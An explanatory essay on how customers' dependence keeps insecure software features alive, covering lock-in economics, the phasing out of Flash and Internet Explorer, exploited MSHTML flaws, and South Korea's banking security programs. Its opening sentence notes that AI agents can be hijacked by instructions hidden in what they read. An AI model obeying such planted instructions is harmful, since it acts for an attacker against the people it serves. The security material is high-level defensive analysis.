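# How business dependence keeps insecure software features alive, from Internet Explorer to AI agents

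## Why businesses keep features they know are unsafe

Once companies depend on a software feature for their daily work, the vendor finds it hard to remove, even after it is widely known to be unsafe. This happened with Internet Explorer, ActiveX controls, Java applets, Office macros and password sign-in for hosted email. It is not yet clear whether the same is happening with AI agents, which are language models that read mail, browse the web or change records on a company's behalf. An attacker can hijack these agents by hiding instructions in what they read.

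### What the dependence consists of

Backward compatibility means that old programs and documents keep working when the software under them changes. For example, a budget spreadsheet from 2004 still opens and adds up correctly in this year's version. Customers value this because they don't want to rebuild the budget for every new version. But a vendor who keeps old features working also keeps old weaknesses in place. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (October 2023), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and counterparts abroad, says that vendors too often include old features for compatibility, and leave many of them switched on, despite the danger.

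A line-of-business application is software that a particular company or sector depends on for its own work, such as an insurer's claims screen or the web page where foremen enter overtime for payroll. Companies often write these applications themselves, or pay a small supplier to, for whatever browser or office suite is standard at the time. There is usually no off-the-shelf replacement.

Lock-in occurs when leaving a product would cost a customer more than staying, even if a better product exists. A law firm may keep a document system it dislikes because 200,000 files are in that system's format and all the secretaries know its menus.

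Often nobody at the company knows which of its systems depend on a feature. The employee who wrote the overtime page has left, or the supplier of the claims screen has closed, and the documentation is lost. The page works, so nobody looks at it until the vendor changes the software it runs on and payroll fails.

The vendor also has little information about which features businesses depend on. Glazkov, a browser engineer, warned in *Going Forward Is Leaving Past Behind* (2014) that a rarely used web feature may be deeply embedded in some company's internal pages, and that removing it will bring loud complaints. Chrome's engineers judge such risks by the share of page visits that a change would break. According to Nielsen's *Notes from the Chrome Team's "Blink principles of web compatibility"*, they consider 0.1% large, and with about 771 billion page views a month, breaking even 0.0001% would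 frustrate one person every three seconds. But business installations have usage reporting turned off, so a feature can look almost unused in these statistics even though an insurer's claims screen needs it every morning.

### Switching costs and the vendor's largest customers

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) says a switching cost arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. Examples include moving a bank account and learning a different software package. A company with its own applications has invested much more than a few days of training. It may have spent millions on a hundred applications written for a browser that was free.

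*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains that a buyer who faces large switching costs is in effect buying a whole series of goods with the first purchase, although the contract usually covers only the present. It also notes that lock-in is seldom absolute. An established market share is an asset to the seller because those buyers will probably come back. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses economic theory to value that asset, and concludes that the present value of a vendor's customers should equal the total cost of them all moving to a competitor.

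When a vendor removes an old feature, customers that rely on it have to rewrite their applications even if they stay. Rewriting them for a competitor's product may cost about the same, in which case the vendor has removed the expense that kept those customers from leaving. The largest customers tend to have the most old applications and the biggest contracts, so vendors have a strong reason to listen to them first.

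The person who decides whether a customer's firm keeps a feature also has their own job to protect. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate, or even defective, from big-name suppliers because that choice is least likely to get them fired. Keeping an old feature running is similarly safer for the decision-maker. If removing it causes an outage, it is obvious who is to blame, but if keeping it leads to a breach years later, that may not be obvious.

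Anderson argues that many applications came to rely on unsafe behaviour because platform vendors needed to attract software developers. A new platform needs developers even more than it needs users, since users follow the applications. Strict security makes developers' work harder, so he writes that mandatory security "would subtract value". He cites Windows 95 and 98, which shipped with little or no security support, and Windows NT, whose access controls often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator privileges. Shipping early and repairing later was rational in a market that tended to reward the first firm to dominate it. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore argue that once a vendor has captured the market, it adds security, even to excess, to lock in its customers.

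By the time a vendor considers tightening security, some existing applications depend on the loose rules. The vendor also has more incentive to add security that protects its revenue than security that puts revenue at risk. Anderson mentions printers that quietly drop from 1200 to 300 dots per inch when they detect a competitor's toner cartridge, which protects the vendor's revenue. A change that breaks an insurer's claims screen could lose the vendor money.

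Cases support this economic explanation of the history, but neither paper measures how much of the insecurity the incentives account for. Anderson notes that the theory of lock-in is controversial. Klemperer names two critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubt that network effects (the extra value a product gains as more people use it) matter much in general, though he thinks theirs is probably a minority view. The dispute has little bearing on the office case, because a company with a hundred old applications would have to pay to rewrite them whether or not network effects matter much.

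### Harm to people outside the decision

In Anderson's account, when a customer in the United States disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, and the banks grew careless until fraud became epidemic. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. As a general rule, Anderson expects trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

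In an example from the economist Hal Varian, a computer user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from taking part in an attack on Amazon. Economists call such a side effect on others an externality, and Anderson and Moore liken insecure machines on the internet to air pollution. Moore and Anderson (2011) also note that hospital directors and insurers buy medical records systems with account management, cost control and research in mind, and that these aims conflict with patients' interest in privacy.

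A hypothetical company has 100 old applications that need an unsafe feature, and replacing them would cost $40,000 each, or $4 million in total. Keeping the feature on creates a 1% chance each year of a breach that would cost the company $20 million, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. Replacement would therefore take 20 years to pay for itself. If the company expects its money to earn 8% a year, losing $200,000 every year forever is equivalent to losing $2.5 million today. That is less than the $4 million cost of replacement, so on its own figures the company is right to wait.

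Suppose the same breach would also cost customers and suppliers $80 million, because thieves use the customers' identities and attackers reach the suppliers through the company's machines. The expected loss to everyone is then 1% of $100 million, or $1 million a year, and replacement pays for itself in four years. At the same 8%, replacement is worthwhile once the harm to others exceeds $12 million. The company keeps waiting because its accounts don't include that harm.

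The 1% chance is the least certain number here. Anderson and Moore argue that most buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so a company would struggle to estimate that chance. If attackers began exploiting the feature and the chance rose to 5%, the company's own expected loss would reach $1 million a year, and replacement would make sense even without counting anyone else's losses. The calculation also assumes that the company replaces everything. If it replaces fifty applications but leaves the feature on everywhere for the other fifty, it will have spent $2 million and may have removed very little of the risk.

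The long-standing legal remedy, as Anderson and Moore put it, is to assign liability to whoever can best manage the risk. They found in 2006 that software vendors had so far passed most of the risk on to others, and they doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law put it back on the company.

### How a vendor withdraws a feature

Deprecation is a vendor's announcement that people should stop using a feature because the vendor will later remove it. Google's *Deprecation policy* for its Chrome browser describes a short process: announce the change, show warnings with a timetable, wait and monitor use, and remove the feature as use falls. Withdrawing a feature that businesses depend on can take five steps: showing a warning, turning the feature off by default, allowing exceptions by policy, limiting it to a site list, and removing it. Adobe's Flash Player, a plug-in that ran video,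 games and other interactive programs inside web pages, went through all five in Chrome. The *Flash Roadmap* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, sets out the sequence, though many of its dates are targets.

A warning takes the vendor little effort, but it leaves the risk with the customer and outsiders, and it works only if someone reads it. Google's policy puts deprecation warnings in the developer console, which programmers open but office staff do not, so if an application's author has left, there may be no one to read them. Chromium had a related problem with Flash. Its general warning at startup might not appear on machines where administrators had enabled the plug-in, so it planned an extra line, starting in May 2020, in the prompt users saw when they started Flash.

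A feature that is off by default still ships but does nothing until someone turns it on. People who never needed it become safer without any inconvenience, while those who do need it face extra clicks and calls to the help desk. Chromium aimed to turn Flash off by default in July 2019, and even users who turned it back on had to give permission again for each site after restarting the browser. CISA wants vendors to make safe defaults the general rule. Many vendors publish a "hardening guide" that customers must follow at their own expense to make a product safe. CISA would replace it with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting. Vendors sometimes reverse a move to safer defaults, as Microsoft did with Office macros in July 2022.

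A policy exception is a setting that lets a company's administrator keep a restricted feature working for the company's staff. The vendor can then change the default for the public without a dispute with its business customers. But the vendor must keep maintaining the old code, the administrator takes responsibility for the choice, and outsiders bear any remaining risk without knowing that anyone made a choice. Chromium's *Shipping changes that are enterprise-friendly* advises developers that such a policy can be temporary, lasting at least three months for a small change and up to a year for a major one, with the version that will end it stated from the start.

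Browser makers do not always set an end date for exceptions to security changes. When Chrome began to block insecure content on otherwise encrypted pages, Google told administrators that one policy for delaying the change would be removed in Chrome 84, but it gave no timeframe for removing the policies that let them allow or block particular addresses. Large sites can also get extra time. LaForge (2016), *Intent to implement*, proposed making Chrome prefer modern web pages to Flash. The proposal exempted the ten sites with the most Flash use for a year, including YouTube, Facebook and Amazon, and promised policy controls for businesses.

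With a site list, the feature works only at addresses that the administrator names. Microsoft's IE mode, which opens old pages inside a newer browser, uses such a list. Keeping the list takes administrators' time. At first, a Chrome administrator could allow Flash across a whole domain, or the whole web, with one wildcard entry. Chromium planned to end that in August 2020 so that administrators would have to audit their use of Flash and enter each address. This gave some companies a reason to inventory that use for the first time.

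If such a list cut the invented company's yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 0.1%, its expected loss would fall to $20,000 a year, and replacement would take two hundred years to pay off. Even with the $80 million of harm to others included, it would take forty. This is a good argument for site lists, and it also explains why the applications on them can stay in use so long. The argument holds only while the list stays short and the addresses on it stay trustworthy.

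When a vendor removes a feature, customers bear the full burden of doing without it, and the vendor risks losing them. Chromium planned to remove Flash in January 2021 with Chrome 88, after which no policy could turn it on. By September 2021, it also planned to stop administrators from enabling Flash in older versions, so that companies could not keep using it by refusing to update (ChromeOS was an exception). Companies that still needed Flash could pay for it. In its notes for Chrome 87, Google referred them to HARMAN, Adobe's licensing partner, whose version would run in an older browser that Chrome could open.

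The same sequence is now under way for XSLT, an old language for turning data files into web pages. According to its notes for Chrome 143, Google plans to end both the business policy and a scheme that lets individual websites keep the feature for a while when it releases Chrome 164. XSLT would then be off for everyone.

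## Internet Explorer and the IE mode that replaced it

Microsoft ended support for Internet Explorer on most editions of Windows 10 in June 2022, but the part that company software depends on still ships with Windows. Microsoft hasn't set a final date for that part, as there was for Flash, or a final version that will include it, as there is for XSLT in Chrome. It has only named a year before which it won't withdraw the part.

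### Why company pages needed this browser

A browser's engine turns the instructions in a web page into something a person can read and click. Internet Explorer's engine is called MSHTML or Trident, and a separate engine, Chakra, runs the JavaScript programs in the page. In the early 2000s most office computers had Internet Explorer because it came with Windows, so the people who wrote company pages tested them in it and often nowhere else. Their pages came to rely on how MSHTML behaved, including where it departed from the published web standards.

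A timesheet page from 2003 might have four columns side by side in a frame 800 pixels wide, each with a set width of 200 pixels, 10 pixels of padding on each side and a 1-pixel border. On many pages of that age, Internet Explorer counted the padding and border as part of the 200 pixels, so the four columns fit exactly. The web standard adds them to the width, so a browser that follows it makes each column 222 pixels wide. The row then needs 888 pixels, and the fourth column drops below the others. Staff could probably tolerate that, but they could not work with a Submit button that does nothing because its script is in VBScript, a language that other major browsers never ran.

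Microsoft could not correct such behaviour in later versions without breaking the pages, so it kept the old behaviour alongside the new. From version 8, released in 2009, Internet Explorer had document modes, settings that make the engine treat a page much as an earlier version would have. Version 11, the last, had modes going back to version 5. The timesheet's columns line up in the oldest mode, and VBScript runs only in the modes before 11.

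Add-ons made companies even more dependent on Internet Explorer. ActiveX controls are programs that a web page can install and run on a visitor's computer, and Browser Helper Objects are programs that load with the browser and can read or change what it shows. Other browsers did not run them. When Microsoft (2021) announced that it would retire Internet Explorer, it promoted its newer browser, Edge, as the only one with built-in support for sites that needed these add-ons. *Securing the Future*, an October 2025 post by Microsoft's Edge security team, lists business applications, older security camera interfaces and some government portals among the sites still in use.

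The 2021 announcement also contains the best-known estimate of the scale, an average of 1,678 legacy applications per enterprise. Microsoft commissioned the figure from Forrester Consulting, which surveyed 40 decision-makers at large companies about their own firms in February 2021. Microsoft does not define a legacy application in the announcement or give the share that needed Internet Explorer. It also had a product to promote, and it recommends Edge in the sentence after the estimate.

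An average over 40 firms can also be far from the typical firm's number. If 38 of them had 500 applications each and two giants had about 24,000 each, the average would still be 1,678. But people tend to leave out applications they have forgotten, which would make the figure too low. The figure is reasonable evidence that some very large companies had hundreds or thousands of old applications, but weak evidence about other companies. At the $40,000 per application assumed for the invented company earlier, replacing 1,678 of them would cost $67 million.

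### From the old browser to IE mode

Microsoft first dealt with the problem inside Internet Explorer. In 2014 it added Enterprise Mode to version 11. This mode imitated version 8 more closely than the document modes did, and administrators could name the sites that needed it in a file called the Enterprise Mode Site List. When Microsoft released the first version of Edge in 2015, companies could use the same list to send old sites from Edge to Internet Explorer, which opened in a separate window, so staff worked with two browsers. IE mode, which came with the rebuilt Edge of 2020, put both engines in one browser.

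In May 2021 Microsoft announced that it would end support for the Internet Explorer 11 desktop program on 15 June 2022 and would support IE mode through at least 2029. The program stayed on people's computers on the retirement date, as Microsoft explained in *Internet Explorer 11 has retired and is officially out of support* (2022). Over the following months, clicking its icon began to open Edge instead. On 14 February 2023, an Edge update that users could not reverse disabled the program.

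Microsoft made several concessions to large customers. It continued to support the desktop program on Windows Server, the Windows 10 edition for the Chinese government, and the long-term editions of Windows 10 that companies install on equipment they seldom change. Microsoft had planned to remove the old icons when it disabled the program. It later let each organisation decide when to remove them, "based on customer feedback", according to its *Internet Explorer 11 desktop app retirement FAQ* (VanAelstyn, 2021), which VanAelstyn updated until 2023.

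Microsoft also learned how much other software used Internet Explorer when its work on retiring the browser accidentally broke some programs that companies used to operate it automatically, for instance to fill in forms. Microsoft restored the old behaviour in updates to Windows 11 in November 2021 and Windows 10 in February 2022, and promised to keep it working after the desktop program was gone.

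VanAelstyn's FAQ includes a question from customers who think 2029 is too soon and want an extension. He answers that Microsoft will support IE mode through at least 2029 and give one year's notice before ending it. Microsoft repeated this to administrators in September 2026 in message MC1473151. Clubic's *Internet Explorer ne veut pas mourir* adds that the message also covers the separate cloud services Microsoft runs for the US government and its Defense Department, and that organisations without IE mode don't need to do anything.

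Press accounts differ on what Microsoft committed to in the message. TechSpot's *Internet Explorer is finally, truly dying* (2026) reports that IE mode and the old engine will both be gone by the end of 2029. In the text that Phonandroid's *Le mode Internet Explorer de Microsoft Edge va disparaître* reproduces in French, Microsoft commits to support until at least the end of 2029. Microsoft has not announced an end date, but Phonandroid thinks an extension is unlikely because the company is strongly pressing customers to update their sites.

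In the same message, Microsoft warns that replacing old applications can take years, depending on their number and complexity. A year's notice is too short for such a project. But a company that starts before the notice may spend money sooner than it needs to, and a date that starts with "at least" encourages it to hope for more time. If enough large customers wait for the notice, they will all tell Microsoft in the same year that they cannot finish. Chrome's developers avoid some of this with a rule that they must state at the start which version will end a temporary policy.

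Phonandroid suggests that AI tools that write simple web services should make the move cheap. That may be true for a small form with a known purpose. The tools help less with a claims screen whose rules nobody has written down, or an ActiveX control whose supplier has closed, because someone must first work out what the old program does.

### How IE mode works

Suppose an insurer's claims screen needs an ActiveX control. An administrator adds the screen's address to the Enterprise Mode Site List, along with the engine and document mode it requires. A policy on the company's computers points Edge to the list, and Edge checks each address a clerk visits against it. Edge opens the claims screen with MSHTML, in the same tab, and returns to its ordinary Chromium engine when the clerk moves on to a site that isn't listed.

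VanAelstyn (2021), in *The dual engine advantage of Internet Explorer Mode*, explains that IE mode uses the actual Internet Explorer 11 engine, so an old page runs on the code it was tested against. He also writes that staff will barely notice the change, as Microsoft intended. The only sign is a small Internet Explorer icon in the address bar. This is convenient for staff, but it means most will never learn to tell when they are using the less secure engine.

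IE mode keeps all of Internet Explorer's document modes and enterprise modes, ActiveX controls, Browser Helper Objects, and the old settings for how far the browser trusts a site. It drops Internet Explorer's toolbars and ignores its settings for home pages and search engines, because Edge supplies the window around the page. Edge extensions still work unless they need to interact with the contents of the old page. Customers therefore keep nearly everything that made their pages depend on Internet Explorer, including the features that attackers have found most useful.

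Signing in needs some care because Edge now contains two engines. Websites recognise a signed-in visitor by a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser keeps until it closes. At first, Edge passed these cookies only from the new engine to the old one. Since March 2022 administrators have been able to share them in both directions, so that a clerk who signs in on the claims screen does not have to sign in again on a modern page.

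The old pages seem to work well in IE mode. Microsoft's compatibility team, App Assure, which helps customers for free, claims a success rate of 99.7%. VanAelstyn does not say which applications that rate covers, but it would mean that about five of 1,678 fail. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline, with 130,000 employees, made Edge with IE mode its default browser. Its head of workplace technology said the company could now be sure that a legacy site would work for anyone who needed it.

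Compiling the list of sites that need IE mode is harder than using it. Microsoft advises administrators to have a group of staff work in Edge as they normally would and report what breaks, then to disable Internet Explorer for that group and move on to the next. This will catch a claims screen on the first morning but may miss a tax page that the payroll office opens once a year. That is partly why Microsoft spread the retirement over several months.

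Small businesses often have no administrator and no site list, so in Edge 92, released in July 2021, Microsoft let users reload any page in IE mode themselves. Edge would then offer to remember the page in a list on that computer. Microsoft also recommended the feature to larger companies as a way to test old sites before adding them to the official list. In June 2022, the process that moved people from Internet Explorer to Edge put a "Reload in IE mode" button on their toolbar. Edge asked every 30 days whether the user still needed the old engine for a remembered site.

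Administrators had used the site list to decide which pages could open in the old engine, but the button let anyone viewing a page make that decision.

### What the surviving engine cost

In *Resurrecting Internet Explorer*, Li (2024), of the security company Check Point, described attacks that used the retired browser itself. The attackers sent shortcut files that looked like PDF books. Opening one started Internet Explorer, even on a fully updated Windows 11 computer, and took it to a page the attackers controlled. The victim still had to click through a couple of warnings. A second trick, in how Internet Explorer displayed file names, was enough to get people to run a malicious program, so the attackers did not need a flaw that would let a web page take over the browser.

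The earliest sample Li found was from January 2023 and the latest from 13 May 2024. Microsoft permanently disabled the Internet Explorer desktop program in February 2023, so for about fifteen months attackers were opening a browser that users could no longer open themselves. Check Point reported the attacks on 16 May 2024, and Microsoft released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2024-38112, on 9 July.

Trend Micro's *CVE-2024-38112* attributes the campaign to a group it calls Void Banshee, which steals information for money from victims in North America, Europe and Southeast Asia. The decoys included textbooks such as *Clinical Anatomy*, and the researchers infer from this that the group was targeting students and highly skilled professionals. The malware stole passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and files from the desktop. Trend Micro does not say how many people lost data.

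Microsoft still fixes security flaws in at least the parts of Internet Explorer that IE mode uses, contrary to Trend Micro's claim that the browser no longer receives security fixes. Microsoft has promised since February 2022, in VanAelstyn's FAQ, to keep repairing those parts through at least 2029, and it did repair this flaw. It told Check Point that the browser is "not inherently unsafe" because it still gets fixes and should have no known exploitable holes. But attackers had been using this flaw for well over a year before Microsoft knew about it, and fixes for known holes could not protect users from it during that time.

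The attacks of August 2025 used IE mode. According to Microsoft's post, attackers set up official-looking websites that asked visitors to reload the page in IE mode. Once a visitor did, the attackers used a flaw in Chakra that Microsoft had not yet patched to run their own code, and a second flaw to get out of the browser and take control of the computer. Without the reload, the page would have stayed in the Chromium engine, where the Chakra flaw was of no use.

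Microsoft has not named the attackers or victims or said how many there were, so the scale of these attacks is not publicly known. Paganini (2025) noted in *Microsoft revamps Internet Explorer Mode in Edge after August attacks* that the company had released no technical details. Microsoft did consider the reports credible enough to change the browser.

The third case came in February 2026, when Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-21513, a flaw in MSHTML that attackers were already using. The engine did not check link addresses carefully enough, so a malicious file could get Windows to open something outside the browser's protections. *Inside the Fix* (Dahan, 2026), an analysis for the internet company Akamai, reports that the flaw affected all versions of Windows. Dahan connected the flaw to a file uploaded to a public malware-scanning service on 30 January. The file contacted an internet address that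 belongs to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored hacking group also known as Fancy Bear.

The link to APT28 is based on that address and on similar findings elsewhere. The Hacker News' *APT28 Tied to CVE-2026-21513 MSHTML 0-Day Exploited Before Feb 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Ukraine's computer emergency team had flagged the same file in connection with APT28's attacks on Microsoft Office, but says only that the group "may have" exploited the MSHTML flaw. Microsoft has confirmed the attacks but has not said who carried them out or who the victims were.

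The attackers used the MSHTML flaw together with one in Windows Shell, the part of Windows that displays folders and the desktop. Microsoft fixed both in February, but its repair to the Shell was incomplete. Help Net Security's *CISA, Microsoft warn of active exploitation of Windows Shell vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026) explains that a computer could still send a scrambled form of the user's password to the attackers when the user merely opened the folder containing the malicious file. Microsoft closed that gap on 14 April and confirmed more than two weeks later that attackers were using it.

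Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, and the one under attack was in Windows Shell again, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that November's exploited flaw was in Outlook. Neither was in MSHTML, Internet Explorer's old engine. Microsoft credits AI tools with much of the increase in the number of flaws it finds. If those tools also work on MSHTML, defenders should find its old flaws faster, but attackers can use similar tools on the engine's code, which has changed little in years.

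### The October 2025 changes

Microsoft responded to the August attacks by removing the easiest ways to open IE mode on consumers' computers. Edge 141 no longer offered the reload command in its main menu, and Edge 142 removed the toolbar button. BetaNews' *Microsoft restrains IE Mode access in Edge because of abuse* quotes a version of the announcement that also mentions the right-click menu. Home users who still need the old engine have to allow it in Edge's settings, add each site to a list there, and reload the page.

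Microsoft calls these extra steps "a significant barrier for even the most determined attackers", but it gives no figures to support the claim, which seems too strong. Fewer people will finish four steps than one, but someone who will click a button because a fake government site told them to might also follow instructions through a settings page. Attackers who depend on large numbers of victims would lose many of them, but a patient attacker guiding one victim by telephone might still succeed. Microsoft also announces no fix for Chakra itself in the post.

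Microsoft had added that button to people's toolbars three years earlier. This was reasonable then, because users had just lost their browser and might come across an old site at any time. But Microsoft gave the button to everyone to help a minority, and attackers then used it against people who had probably never needed it.

Microsoft left the IE mode rules unchanged for enterprise devices, which Edge defines as computers on which someone has set any IE mode policy, because a change could have stopped claims handling at thousands of insurers overnight. A strict site list would probably have blocked the attacks, but not every company has one. In 2021, Microsoft had suggested letting staff reload any page in IE mode for testing. A company that did this and never turned the setting off could still have the opening that Microsoft had just closed for consumers. Microsoft's post advises everyone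 to move off the old technology as soon as possible, but it doesn't tell administrators to check for that setting.

### A list of sites and an engine on every machine

The case for the site list is that it confines the danger to pages the company knows. If the insurer allows MSHTML only for its own claims screen, an attacker who wants to reach the old engine through Edge must first take over that screen or tamper with the list. The list also shows what the company still has to replace. Microsoft's cloud version tracks changes to it, so an auditor can see who added a site and when. This is a large improvement over the years when staff used Internet Explorer for the whole web.

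The list controls only Edge, but other software can use the engine too. In the 2024 attacks, a shortcut file opened the retired Internet Explorer directly, so Edge never checked a list. Dahan warns that attackers could reach the 2026 flaw through any program that embeds MSHTML. A strict list would have made a difference only in the attacks of August 2025. Three publicised cases are not a representative sample, but they do show that Microsoft has limited IE mode to known pages without limiting the engine itself in the same way.

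MSHTML is part of every copy of Windows 11, including those on home computers that have never opened an old company page. A student who downloaded a fake anatomy textbook at home was exposed partly because insurers, hospitals and government offices needed the engine to remain available. Those organisations benefit and Microsoft keeps their business, but the student had no say and in practice could do little beyond installing updates. As with the invented company's breach, the harm to outsiders does not appear in the accounts of the companies that still need the engine.

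In Microsoft's favour, removing MSHTML would break other programs that use it to display their own help pages or forms, and the owners of those programs may not know they depend on it. The automated programs that Microsoft accidentally broke in 2021 were a small example. Modern engines have serious flaws too. Krebs on Security reports that in November Google patched Chrome's sixth zero-day of 2026, a flaw that attackers use before the maker has a fix. By that count, Chrome had more zero-days in a year than have been publicised in MSHTML since 2024.

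But that comparison leaves out how much each engine is used and how quickly its maker repairs it. Nearly everyone uses Chrome, billions of them every day, so attackers have far more reason to study it. MSHTML's flaws put everyone at risk for the sake of software that only a few people still need. When Microsoft was encouraging people to leave Internet Explorer in 2021, it pointed out that the browser received security fixes monthly, while Edge could get urgent ones within days or even hours. The Edge team also acknowledges that Internet Explorer lacks the layers of protection that newer browsers have.

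Microsoft could in principle ship Windows without the MSHTML engine and install it only where an administrator asks for it. This would apply "off by default" to the code itself, so a malicious shortcut on a home computer would have no engine to open. Programs that embed MSHTML would fail on machines where nobody had known to ask for it, and Microsoft would learn which programs were affected from the complaints. It could start with new home computers, which have the fewest old programs, and leave business editions for later.

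Ending IE mode would not accomplish this on its own. In 2022 Microsoft also told developers that it would continue to support programs that use MSHTML on all Windows platforms, and it gave no end date. The Internet Explorer desktop program may last beyond 2029 in some places, because Microsoft supports it on the exempted editions of Windows for as long as it supports those editions. Microsoft plans to support one of them, Windows Server 2022, until October 2031.

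## ActiveX controls and South Korea's banks

ActiveX is one of the features that IE mode still supports for old company pages. The best-known case of dependence on it is South Korea, where bank customers needed it to bank online from 2002 until about 2015. The banks have since stopped using it, but in October 2026 nearly half of them still made customers install programs that do the same jobs.

### What a control can do

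An ActiveX control runs with the rights of the person using the computer, whether a web page or an Office document loads it. If a clerk can open, change and delete the files in a folder, a control on a page the clerk visits can too. Ordinary scripts in a page cannot, because the browser runs them in a sandbox, which keeps them from accessing the computer's files or devices.

Companies built on ActiveX because it let web pages do things the browser's sandbox blocked. A warehouse could put its stock system on a web page and use a control to read the barcode scanner and print labels. Staff installed the control by clicking a prompt, so technicians didn't have to visit each desk. But once a control is on a computer, a malicious page may be able to call it too, and a bug in the control can give that page the user's rights on that computer.

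Microsoft left ActiveX out of the first version of Edge in 2015. It turned the controls off by default in Office 2024 and, in 2025, in the subscription versions of Office. Users and administrators can still turn them back on in Office.

### A cipher that browsers did not support

In the late 1990s the United States controlled strong encryption much as it controlled missiles. As the Korean broadcaster SBS recounts in *올해는 정말 설치형 보안 프로그램 지옥에서 벗어날 수 있을까?*, American browsers could use 128-bit keys at home but only 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and computers of the time could find the right one in about three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would take 2^88 times as long, or more than 10^23 years.

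South Korea wanted its citizens to shop and bank online, so the government developed its own 128-bit cipher, SEED, and required banks and public bodies to use it. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government also hoped to protect Korean industry and promote research on encryption. Internet Explorer did not support SEED. A bank therefore had to install its own encryption program on each customer's computer and connect it to the web page, and an ActiveX control could do both.

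The Digital Signature Act of 1999 created another need for a control. It gave certificates from nationally approved issuers the same legal force as a handwritten signature. A certificate is a file that identifies a person, and a matching secret key signs that person's transactions. From 2002 the certificates were compulsory for internet banking and much online shopping. Customers kept the certificate and key on their hard disks, where a web page could not read them without a control. Sites therefore still needed the control after the United States relaxed its export rules and browsers got better encryption.

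In 2005 a thief planted a keylogger, a program that records typing, on a bank customer's computer, used it to get the password to the customer's certificate, and took money from the account. It was South Korea's first internet banking theft by hacking. In 2006 regulators responded by requiring internet banking to come with security programs, including protection against intruders and keyloggers. Security companies also wrote these programs as ActiveX controls, because the banks' customers already had a browser that could run them.

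The number of certificates passed 10 million in 2005 and 30 million in 2014, when it roughly matched the size of the workforce. Customers who wanted to bank online needed Internet Explorer and had to click through one installation prompt after another, a result SBS describes as "ActiveX hell".

### Reforms that left the choice to the banks

Hyoungshick Kim, Jun Ho Huh and Ross Anderson studied Korean internet banking in 2010 and advised banks to use as few browser add-ons as possible. The government began to act in 2014, after the Korean television drama *My Love from the Star* became a hit in China. Chinese fans who wanted the coat its star wore could not buy it from Korean online shops because they could not get a Korean certificate. President Park Geun-hye raised the problem, and the financial regulator dropped the certificate requirement for online card payments, but not for bank transfers.

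In 2015, the year Microsoft left ActiveX out of Edge, the government went further and removed the legal requirements to use the certificate in internet banking and to install security programs. Almost all financial companies still required the programs under their own policies. Yun and colleagues think this was probably because changing technology was expensive and difficult. Each bank had written its sign-in and payment pages around its suppliers' programs.

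The government decided in 2018 to end the certificate's privileged status, and the change took effect in December 2020. Banks could then accept a six-digit PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan on equal terms with the certificate. The reform dealt only with proof of identity, so it did not affect the firewalls and keyboard protection that bank sites also required.

Each of these changes removed a requirement on the banks, but none limited what they could demand of their customers. Some smaller public services did not finish moving away from ActiveX. Yun and colleagues found government sites that still used it and sent visitors back to Internet Explorer.

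### Programs that replaced the controls

Yun and colleagues call the ActiveX generation of this software Korea Security Applications (KSA) 1.0 and its successor KSA 2.0. KSA 2.0 consists of ordinary programs that customers download and install. They mainly manage certificates, encrypt what the customer types, block suspicious network traffic and collect details of the computer that help a bank spot unusual transactions.

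When a customer opens a bank's site, a script on the page tries to contact the program on the customer's computer. If it gets no response, the site sends the customer to an installation page. The program acts as a small web server that needs to serve only that computer. The page sends it requests, such as "read this certificate", and the program does what the browser's sandbox would have prevented the page from doing. It works with Chrome as well as Internet Explorer. It starts with the computer and keeps running after the customer leaves the bank's site.

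This last feature makes the replacement worse than ActiveX in one respect. A page had to load an ActiveX control before the control could do anything, and only Internet Explorer would load it. The new programs listen for requests all day, whichever browser the customer uses, and are safe only if they reject requests from everyone except the bank.

Palant (2023), a software developer who examined several of the programs, found that a typical bank site required five and suggested a sixth to manage the others. The selection varied by bank. South Koreans held 207 million internet banking registrations in 2022, about four per person, so someone with ordinary finances could easily need a dozen programs. The banks also distribute the programs themselves, usually with no central source of updates, so a customer's version depends on which bank supplied it.

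### Nineteen flaws in seven programs

The study by Yun and colleagues is the most thorough examination of KSA 2.0. The researchers, from KAIST, Korea University, Sungkyunkwan University and the security company Theori, selected seven programs that leading banks required. They tested each program from the outside, reverse-engineered its code where they could, and fed some of the programs large amounts of malformed input to see whether they crashed. They found 19 vulnerabilities, at least one in every program. At the government's request, they did not name the products.

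Two of the flaws were in programs meant to stop keyloggers. Such a program intercepts each keystroke near the keyboard driver, encrypts it and passes it to the bank's page, which decrypts it. In one product the program and the page shared the key, so a malicious page could start the same service and read what the user typed, including in other programs. The protection these programs offer is also doubtful, because an intruder with enough access to record keystrokes can usually take over the browser too and read the text after the page decrypts it.

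The programs also weakened the way browsers check that a website is genuine. A browser trusts a site if an authority on the computer's list has vouched for it, and all seven programs added their own authority to that list. One product's installer contained its authority's secret key, which the researchers extracted and used to vouch for a fake google.com. Someone who controlled a café's Wi-Fi could have used the key to impersonate websites to any customer who had installed the program. Uninstalling it would probably not have protected them, because five of the seven programs left their authority on the list when removed. In another product, the researchers could run their own code on a user's computer if the user visited a malicious page.

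The researchers surveyed 400 people who matched South Korea's internet users by age and sex. Of the 378 who banked online, 368, or 97%, had installed the software, and the other ten were unsure. Across the whole sample, 59% said they did not understand what it did. Only 15% knew that it runs all the time, and most thought it ran only while they were on their bank's website. Slightly more than half would not have used it if given the choice.

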